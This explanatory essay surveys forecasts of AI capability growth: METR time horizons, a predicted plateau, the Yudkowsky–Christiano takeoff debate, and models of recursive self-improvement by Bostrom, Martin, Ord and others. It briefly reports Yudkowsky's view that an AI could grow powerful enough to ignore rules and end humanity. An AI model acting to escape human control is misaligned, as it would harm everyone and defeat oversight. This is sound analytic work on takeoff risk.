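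METR's exponential trend reflects more than a choice of scale, because task lengths come from timing people, and long tasks could have turned out no harder for AI than short ones. Lewis explains the trend by proposing that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. On his account, a slightly harder problem takes a person several times as long, and a less able person needs a fixed multiple of an expert's time. Psychologists' studies of test completion times generally fit this pattern. If he is right, steady improvement in AI produces exponential growth in time horizons because they are measured in human working time.

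Treating minutes as the true scale of capability leads to strange conclusions. Lewis uses estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that upgrade was a larger advance than all earlier progress since the beginning of computing. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

Hours still have a practical advantage as a measure, because employers pay for work by the hour. Lewis accepts this but argues that a system able to do eight-hour tasks can't necessarily do a day's work, and that the economic effects also depend on products and habits. He thinks economic data are the least bad summary of AI's overall progress. For narrower questions, he would use concrete indicators, such as the number of security incidents or the price of insurance against them.

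Some forecasts can be made even if doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps in ability. Predicting when a system will complete half of all month-long software tasks, for example, requires a good trend in time horizons.

### The forecast of a plateau

The speed-up could also be temporary. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a levelling-off fits METR's data at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's growth, in minutes per year, peaks at its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and then slows.

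They then proposed a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability that comes from a model's size, data and general training, and "reasoning" is the extra ability that comes from training it to reason at length. Each follows its own S-curve, and the γs set their weights. The reasoning component is zero for systems without reasoning. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this account, reasoning took over as growth in base ability was slowing, and progress will level off unless another breakthrough follows. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

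Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last of these points. This simplified version can't reproduce the 2024 speed-up, because each component slows as it approaches its limit and the proportional growth rate can only fall. The fitted model can reproduce it because reasoning adds a new source of growth partway through.

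The simple S-curve's typical error on past horizons was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its trend to minimise proportional errors. An error of 20 minutes would be enormous for GPT-4 and small for GPT-5, so measuring in minutes favours curves that fit the most recent systems. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative. The version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

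Later measurements contradict both versions of the forecast. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In June 2025 the best systems had horizons of about 100 minutes on METR's original tasks, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and even the lower bound of its very wide uncertainty interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling.

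The two-part model allowed more growth. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, METR's old rate, it would have risen from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes to about six hours in July 2026, when the two forecasts were due to separate. Reasoning would have been about halfway to its limit by then and base ability close to its limit, so the horizon could only roughly double again, to perhaps 12 or 13 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours. They measured those horizons on new tasks that may be harder for AI than older tasks of the same length.

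The blog post *METR Time Horizons* made a milder forecast. It attributed the fast growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand quickly while it used only a small share of their computing power. Once that share became large, the post argued, growth would probably return to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027. The November results show no such return in 2026, but it could still happen in 2027.

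These results rule out a plateau at the levels and dates that Ge and colleagues estimated, but not an S-curve with a later inflection point, which would look almost exponential today. Their forecast was also conditional on no new breakthrough as large as reasoning. Further growth could come from AI's contribution to AI research, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

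## Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano: a sudden jump or smooth acceleration

If AI starts to do much of the work of improving AI, trends fitted to past scores may stop holding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano both expect growth to become extremely fast at that stage, but they disagree about what comes just before it. Yudkowsky expects self-improvement to take hold abruptly once AI passes a threshold, perhaps only a month or even an hour after it was still mediocre at improving itself. Christiano expects weaker versions of each ability to come first, so that AI speeds up research a little, then more, over several years.

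Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument back to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates two questions that people often merge in this argument. One is whether better AI will speed up AI research until growth is nearly vertical. The other is whether capability will jump at around the human level even without that feedback. Yudkowsky expects both, Hanson expects neither, and Christiano expects only the feedback.

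### A nuclear pile just below the threshold

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question in writing, Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile. Each generation of neutrons releases the next, and the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each one produces. If an outside source adds one neutron per generation, the number of neutrons levels off at 1,000 with a factor of 0.999, but with a factor of 1.001 it passes 22 million after 10,000 generations and keeps growing. Yudkowsky points out that an almost self-sustaining pile existed an hour before the first self-sustaining one, but early nuclear systems produced little power.

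This comparison shows that a tiny change in the factor can transform the eventual outcome, but not that the outcome arrives quickly. At a factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. That is a short time in a nuclear pile, but it would be 58 years if each round of AI improvement took a month. An abrupt takeoff therefore needs very short rounds or a factor that soon rises well above 1. Yudkowsky expects such conditions because developers could give a working system 100 times as many chips and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times faster than a human brain.

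By the same arithmetic, a pile with a factor of 0.5 settles at twice the outside supply, one with 0.9 at ten times, and one with 0.99 at a hundred times. If the factor for AI research rose slowly, human researchers would see their output multiply long before AI could carry on the research alone, which would give them some warning.

Christiano expects something like smooth acceleration. In his example, AI makes AI research twice as fast, doubles the pace again after six months, and again after another three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into a year, so a continuous takeoff can still be explosive. He argues that if one system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. He allows for a sudden takeoff if people refuse to use AI for AI research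 and then change their minds.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold is human evolution. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection produced humans from a similar ape through fairly few genetic changes, and brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design nuclear reactors. He infers that a small change in a mind's design can make it capable in many fields at once.

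Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful and so would build in general ability as soon as it helped, even in a weak form. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because different pressures might produce a smoother path but nobody has shown that they will. The human case is good evidence that very general designs are possible, but weak evidence about how suddenly engineers will reach them.

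They also disagree about where breakthroughs happen. Christiano thinks large jumps come mostly in neglected fields. He attributes the rapid progress of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led until then. With trillions of dollars invested in AI, he expects easy leads of that kind to be gone. Yudkowsky answers that even a crowded field has neglected approaches. He gives the example of the Wright brothers, whose aircraft accounted for very little of the world's spending on transport. In AI, he argues, somebody could put $1 billion into the right approach before anyone else had put in $100 million.

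### Christiano's test of world output

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. He also expects it to double over eight years before it doubles over two. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with the 3–4% he gave as the current rate in 2021.

A takeoff that failed the test would have almost no precedent. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two candidates, both before 3000 BC. The meaning of "slow" varies, though. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves the word for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and calls one lasting months or years "moderate".

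Yudkowsky predicts that the four-year doubling of economic output will never come, partly because of regulation. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would barely matter when approval takes years. He expects ordinary economic growth until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the rules, and then the end of humanity. Christiano thinks it unlikely that every country would block AI from improving factories, robots, solar panels and data centres.

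The test therefore measures AI's impact, and a takeoff could fail it even though capability had risen without a single jump.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom describes takeoff with one ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

I is the system's intelligence, O (optimisation power) is the effort put into improving it, and R (recalcitrance) is how hard it is to improve. Intelligence grows at a rate proportional to O/R, so it grows twice as fast if the effort doubles or the recalcitrance halves.

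Suppose human researchers supply a constant effort c, and resistance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I. The equation becomes dI/dt = cI, which is exponential growth. Once the system can apply all its intelligence to its own improvement, the effort is c + I:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I = cI + I²

The proportional growth rate is now c + I, so it rises as the system improves. When I equals c, the system contributes as much as all the humans. After that it contributes more than they do, and the equation gives infinite intelligence in a finite time.

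Yudkowsky had proposed a similar equation in 2008. He imagined computer speed doubling every 18 months of researchers' working time, and then imagined the researchers running on those computers, so that each improvement made them think faster. The first doubling would then take 13 months instead of 18, the second would take 6.5, and an infinite series of doublings would take 26 months in total.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that resistance, R, falls. If R stayed constant, the same feedback would produce only exponential growth, and if R rose in proportion to I, yearly progress would become nearly constant. The assumption that R falls is based on the premise that roughly constant effort produced exponential progress. But spending on AI research and computing power has grown enormously, so the same progress could have come from rising effort against steady or rising resistance.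 The philosopher Toby Ord works out the general conditions for singular growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

The equation also describes only one project. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* considers several projects and finds that a single winner is unlikely if they share or license their algorithms. If the leaders keep their improvements secret, the top project could pull well ahead.

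### Martin's model: how abrupt and how strong

In Bostrom's version, self-improvement switches from off to on when AI reaches a certain level. Sammy Martin replaced the switch with a dial in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, from 2020:

dI/dt = cI + s × f(I) × I², where f(I) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − I_AGI)))

The function f(I) is the share of a system's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself. It follows an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and reaches one half at I_AGI, the level that Martin identifies with human-level general AI. The parameter d sets how abruptly self-improvement begins, from a gradual onset when d is small to Bostrom's switch when d is very large. The parameter s sets how powerful self-improvement is once it works.

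To compare the model with Christiano's test, Martin treats I as world output and scales time so that output doubles every 23 years without self-improvement. He calls this step "irresponsible", and it does ignore the gap between capability and impact. The table shows how many years each doubling takes, with c = 1, a starting level of 1 and a threshold of 4.

| Onset | Strength | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 | 32 to 64 |
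|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual (d = 0.5) | 5 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Abrupt | 5 | 23 | 23 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradual (d = 0.5) | 0.1 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 11 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Abrupt | 0.1 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 11 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

The first two rows match Martin's own results, which he rounds to 9, 4 and 1 years for the gradual case and 23, 23 and 1 for the abrupt one. (He gives the threshold for this run as 3, but his figures fit a threshold of 4.)

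With strong self-improvement, the two cases differ mainly before the threshold. In the abrupt case, output grows by 3% a year until I reaches 4, when the growth rate jumps to 63%, though the level of output doesn't jump. In the gradual case, the rate is already 11% when I is 2 and 33% when it is 4. By the time I reaches 8, the rates are fairly close, at about 109% in the gradual case and 124% in the abrupt one, so it would be hard to tell from the later data alone which kind of takeoff had happened.

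The gradual, strong case passes Christiano's test, because a doubling in 3.9 years comes before any one-year doubling. The abrupt, strong case fails. Both weak cases pass, including the one with an abrupt onset, because growth has to speed up a lot before output doubles in a year. The result therefore depends on how strong self-improvement is as well as how suddenly it begins.

Martin also concludes that smoother progress brings general AI sooner. In the table's strong cases, the gradual path reaches the threshold after 13 years and the abrupt one after 46. Much of this difference comes from the shape of the curve. With d = 0.5, a system at the starting level can already use 18% of its intelligence to improve itself, so output initially grows at nearly 6% a year instead of 3%.

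The comparison also fixes the threshold at 4 in both cases, although people who expect a jump may think the threshold is close. If it were 1.5 in the abrupt case, self-improvement would take hold after about 13 years, as it does in the other case. Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. He says the expected date when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on one's theory of how intelligence grows.

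### When one task stops being the limit

Martin's equation represents intelligence as a single number, but research consists of many tasks that can't replace each other. Once AI does one task extremely quickly, the remaining tasks limit how fast research proceeds. This is a reason to expect smooth growth even if individual abilities jump.

Take a project with ten steps of equal length, none of which anyone can skip. AI makes the steps 100 times faster, one after another:

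| Steps that are 100 times faster | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the whole project | 1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 100 |

The first hundredfold jump would look very large on a benchmark for that step, but it would speed up the project by only about 11%. Five such jumps would double the project's speed. A measure that covers many necessary tasks should therefore rise much more smoothly than scores on individual tasks.

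Making the last step 100 times faster, by contrast, raises the speed of the whole project from 9.2 to 100, because no slow steps remain. The smoothing gets weaker as AI masters more of the steps, and it disappears if many steps speed up together. In this example a sudden jump is most likely near full automation, and how long that final stage takes is a central question in Davidson's model.

Christiano allows for such limits by defining his milestone as AI that doubles the output of the entire field of AI research, with all practical delays included. Yudkowsky asked whether slow journal editors could then postpone the milestone indefinitely. Christiano accepted that if human gatekeepers came to dominate the process, the milestone would never arrive and his forecast would be wrong.

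Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of it would be. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires, or how good the results are for a fixed budget. He conceded that the hard part might be combining different tasks into a measure that people care about.

### One ability that holds back many tasks

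Success rates on many tasks could also jump together if the tasks all depend on the same missing ability. Suppose a job needs five abilities and goes wrong if any of them fails. Four work 95% of the time, but the fifth, perhaps learning from several weeks of experience, works 1% of the time. The system then finishes 0.8% of such jobs. If the fifth ability also reaches 95%, the system finishes 77%, and the same happens on every other job of this kind. Before the change, benchmarks for the other four abilities would be nearly saturated and would not predict the jump.

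*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* compares this to a machine with missing gears. Its example is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain. An emulation that is 99% complete would probably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that any of a dozen factors could be the last missing piece.

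A jump could happen even without a missing gear if only a few breakthroughs remain, since each would then account for a large share of the remaining progress. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines "few" as at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs. AI has had about three paradigms so far, such as deep learning, and perhaps thirty smaller breakthroughs. On this reasoning, rapid progress can be evidence for a jump as well as against one, because it suggests that few breakthroughs are left.

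Christiano answers that the missing ability would itself arrive in weak forms first. If the fifth ability went from 1% to 20%, then 50%, then 95%, the system would finish 16%, 41% and then 77% of the jobs. Developers would also concentrate on whatever was holding back so much valuable work. The disagreement is therefore partly about engineering, because some abilities may work a little when half built, while others may not work at all. Nobody can tell which kind the missing ability is from the scores of systems that lack it.

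Training AI to reason at length is the closest recent example. It sped up progress in mathematics and programming at the same time, though not on WeirdML. Much of the gain came over many months and several releases.

### The record since 2021

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. By that standard, the surprises in recent AI scores are small. Claude Fable 5.2's record ECI was about five months ahead of the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about 16 months ahead of the old seven-month doubling trend extended from GPT-4o, but other systems, such as o1, were released between those two models.

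This fits Christiano's picture better than a history of isolated leaps would. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and in 2021 he thought OpenAI's Codex was not yet useful. He also expected investment to rise rapidly, from roughly $10 billion a year on AI research to trillions before the takeoff. Yudkowsky said that a world with so much AI investment and revenue sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending hasn't reached the level Christiano described, but its enormous growth is evidence for Christiano's view.

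Christiano wrongly expected competitors to erode Nvidia's large markup on AI chips. Yudkowsky also gave AI better odds than Christiano did of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. That result supports the expectation of fast progress, but it does not by itself show a sudden jump.

None of this rules out a threshold. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he couldn't claim to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if it leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that a view compatible with both outcomes shouldn't get credit for predicting either one. This vagueness also makes Yudkowsky's position hard to refute, because smooth progress below a threshold is weak evidence of what happens above it. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that a large jump is more likely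 in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are very rare, but considers the question open.

Christiano's test is also unresolved, because world output has not yet doubled over any four-year period in the AI boom. If AI took off within the next year or two, there would be no time for such a doubling first, so the takeoff would count as fast by his definition even if the ECI and time horizons had climbed smoothly throughout.

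Measuring the pace of AI research could be more informative, but a doubling of that pace would fit both views. Christiano expects such a doubling early in a smooth acceleration. In Yudkowsky's analogy of a nuclear pile, it corresponds to a multiplication factor of 0.5, and how quickly that factor is rising then matters most.

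## Ord's analysis of self-improving AI: when growth is faster than exponential

Bostrom's equation leads to infinite intelligence in a finite time if AI keeps getting easier to improve. The idea behind the equation goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

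Self-improving AI won't necessarily make progress explode, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the machines might run short of something they can't produce quickly, such as computer chips. Whether progress explodes depends on whether the machines' growing ability outweighs these obstacles.

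### One exponent, three kinds of growth

The standard way to model this contest is the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI system's level, k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly the pace depends on A. If r is 1, a system twice as good improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential. If r is below 1, it improves less than twice as fast, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is above 1, growth is singular, meaning A passes every finite level before a fixed date.

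Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes two years.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 4 | 8 | 16 | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 2.8 | 4 | 5.7 | Infinite |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 | Infinite |
| 1.1 | 2 years | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 30 years |
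| 1.5 | 2 years | 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 6.8 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 years |

With an r of 1.1, the first six doublings take about 10 years, compared with 12 years for exponential growth. The two paths would be hard to tell apart for most of that decade, although only the faster one leads to a singularity.

### How AI labour can raise the exponent

Economists' models of research start from a less explosive equation, which Charles Jones published in 1995:

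dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way or make the same discovery twice. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The term β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A takes 41% longer than the last. Jones argued that technology had grown steadily because the number of researchers had kept rising.

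AI could make the size of the workforce depend on the technology itself. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can, and let A be the efficiency with which it uses computing power. The workforce is then L = CA, where C is the computing power available for research. Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

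If C stays constant, this is the standard equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is singular when λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, instead of 41% more. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, even though AI does all the research.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years of full automation.

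AI has not yet automated all of this research, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether it already contributes enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. They calculate that each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%. On their figures, tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 7 ECI points, but finding the next tripling takes about three times as much research effort. At 9% a point, 7 points less than double research productivity, so they don't make up for the extra effort required. Cunningham and colleagues add that the effect has been getting stronger.

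### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the standard equation, all growth that is faster than exponential is also singular. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord's paper of August 2026, shows that this comes from the choice to raise A to a fixed power. Ord starts from the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Since f(A) is the speed of improvement at level A, climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

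t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this total is finite. Super-exponential growth requires the proportional growth rate, f(A)/A, to rise without limit, which is a weaker condition.

The growth rate A log A meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one. It gives A(t) = A₀^(e^t), so log A grows exponentially. If log A doubles every year and A starts at 2, A reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and 4.3 billion after five. The first doubling of A takes 12 months, the second 7, the third 5 and the fourth 3.9.

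These doubling times shrink towards zero, but only about as quickly as the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which adds up to infinity. A therefore stays finite at every date. A slightly faster-growing function, A(log A)², makes the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16. That series has a finite sum, so growth is singular.

If A is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as the others' discoveries accumulate, total progress could be proportional to A log A. Ord found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had argued for the same equation in 2003 because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord accepts that the case is fragile, because if ideas get harder to find at any constant rate β, however small, the effect eventually outweighs the logarithm and growth falls below exponential.

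### Growth in cycles

The equations so far assume that a slightly better system immediately starts doing slightly better research. In reality, researchers or AI systems must first design, train and deploy the improved version. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether growth can be singular.

Suppose a system's level, A, starts at 1 and each cycle of improvement adds A². The level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3.3 million. Under the corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², the level reaches infinity in the time it takes to complete one cycle, when the system that improves in cycles has only reached 2. Larger gains per cycle can't make that system reach infinity by any given date if every cycle takes at least a day, because only a finite number of cycles can finish by then and each adds a finite amount.

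AI may not improve in neat steps, since companies run many overlapping projects and make small upgrades all the time. Ord also considers a continuous version, in which today's pace of progress depends on how good AI was some fixed time ago. The fixed delay also rules out a singularity in this version, because the pace during each period of that length depends on AI's capability in the previous period, which was finite.

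The generation time can shrink, however. For growth in cycles, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the cycles continue.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second case is singular, because its cycles take a finite total time.

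Having a singularity doesn't make a system faster in practice. If a singular and a non-singular system both start at 1, the non-singular one reaches 2 after a year, 2,048 after 22 months and a number with 620 digits after 25 months. The singular one needs almost ten years to gain 10 points, and its singularity arrives after about a century. The theorem classifies what happens in the limit, so it doesn't determine which process would be more disruptive over the next few years.

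Doubling times can't be used in place of generation times, because they can shrink while generation times stay the same. Suppose a company releases a new system every six months, and successive releases improve on the previous one by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. The next release still takes six months, even though the falling doubling time makes a singularity look close.

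### Solomonoff's example

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) described an explosion in which the price of computing power halves in shorter and shorter cycles. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* assumes that the price halves every four years when humans do the research, and that it should halve in two years once computers contribute as much research as the whole community of computer scientists. As the price falls, the same spending buys more artificial researchers, who lower the price still faster. If annual spending is enough to buy a tenth of that community's research capacity at the starting price, his equations reach infinity after about 11 years. With ten times the spending, they reach it in under five years.

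Solomonoff considered infinity "a bit high" but thought a hundredfold increase in research capacity was very likely within the 11 years. He compared the result to all the major inventions and discoveries of the previous century arriving in a single year.

Ord retells the example in a simpler form. AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines, so the following doublings take one year, half a year, a quarter of a year, and so on. The total time approaches four years, since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4.

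Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 0.25 years, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The fourth doubling takes 0.25 years and ends at 3.75 years. The fifth would have taken 0.125 years but now takes 0.25, as does every later one. From then on, growth is an ordinary exponential with four doublings a year.

| Years elapsed | No feedback | Feedback, no minimum time | Feedback, 0.25-year minimum |
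|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | Singularity | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | – | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 8,192 |

The minimum removes the singularity, but after six years computers are still about a thousand times faster than they would have been without feedback.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that computer speeds don't have to grow exponentially from one generation to the next for this argument to work. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the cycle times shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9, ..., and their sum is finite. If it is only n times as fast, they shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., so their sum is infinite and there is no singularity.

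### How short can a cycle get?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI good at research, so those gains should soon run out. Better methods for a model's initial training take months to develop and use, and replacing today's chip-making technology takes decades. AI might shorten each of these loops considerably, but some delay would probably remain.

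Ord therefore suggests that capability grows in four stages. It first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, cycles get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than in the first stage, provided that each cycle still improves AI by the same percentage. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth in this stage would be linear. Finally, capability levels off as AI approaches some limit, such as the best performance possible with a given type of hardware or training data.

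Chan and colleagues note that current training runs can take three months or more, which is longer than the five weeks in which their fast scenario produces a year's worth of progress. The scenario would still be possible if each generation delivered roughly two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Developers might also shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much these workarounds could help.

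Their paper cites Ord's, but nobody appears to have published a direct reply to his theorem. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, makes the compatible points that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next and that accelerating growth is not the same as a finite-time singularity.

A rebuttal might not matter much for policy, because Chan and colleagues' warnings don't depend on a singularity. They use "intelligence explosion" for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Ord agrees that growth can be dangerous without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

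### Why early measurements can't settle it

Suppose AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, AI would be about 310 times better after a year, and its level would still be finite at every later date. Under the standard equation, however, a rising growth rate implies a future singularity.

Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. An exponent above 1 today is evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is evidence against it, but progress could still slow down later, or accelerate enough to make up for a slow start. Besides the exponent itself, he recommends tracking how it is changing and how far generation times can fall, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report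 those times.

Cunningham and colleagues describe one way an acceleration could end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before. AI progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, unless AI also learned to improve the other process. They expect such growth spurts where results are easy to check.

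### More researchers or better ones?

In L = CA, A measures efficiency. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but they are no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that economists have still not modelled an intelligence explosion. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

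Efficiency could even become infinite in the model while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work. If computing were free, developers might be able to solve any problem with checkable answers but still have no good way to train AI for work that can't be scored automatically. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones needed for most of the economy. AI progress could accelerate in the narrow capabilities alone.

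Some measures can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If a system goes from one mistake in every 100 tasks to one in 1,000 and then to none, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, but its accuracy rises only from 99% to 100%. METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like METR's, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. The problem comes from scales with a fixed maximum, such as accuracy, and not from taking logarithms, because if A grows without limit, so does log A.

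Tadepalli (October 2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds the distinction into a model. He objects that the usual equation treats quantity as a perfect substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than a leading scientist. In his model, research consists of many tasks that can only partly replace one another. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing power.

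Progress accelerates indefinitely only if two ratios both exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − s) × growth rate of research effort)

The parameter s measures how easily tasks can replace one another, from 0 (not at all) towards 1. With the model's main value of 0.61, infinitely efficient AI that could do half the tasks would make research only about six times as productive, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI became able to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the company would spread the same computing power more thinly. If it employed 1,000 researchers and had chips that could do the work of 1,000 more, automation could at most double its research effort.

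Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year while the number of researchers grows 2.4-fold. Comparing the logarithms of those figures gives efficiency returns of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon and attributes 46% of its growth to better software. In METR's task set, each doubling of the horizon makes about 60% of the remaining work automatable. The share of work that only humans can do therefore falls by about 69% a year from software progress alone, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

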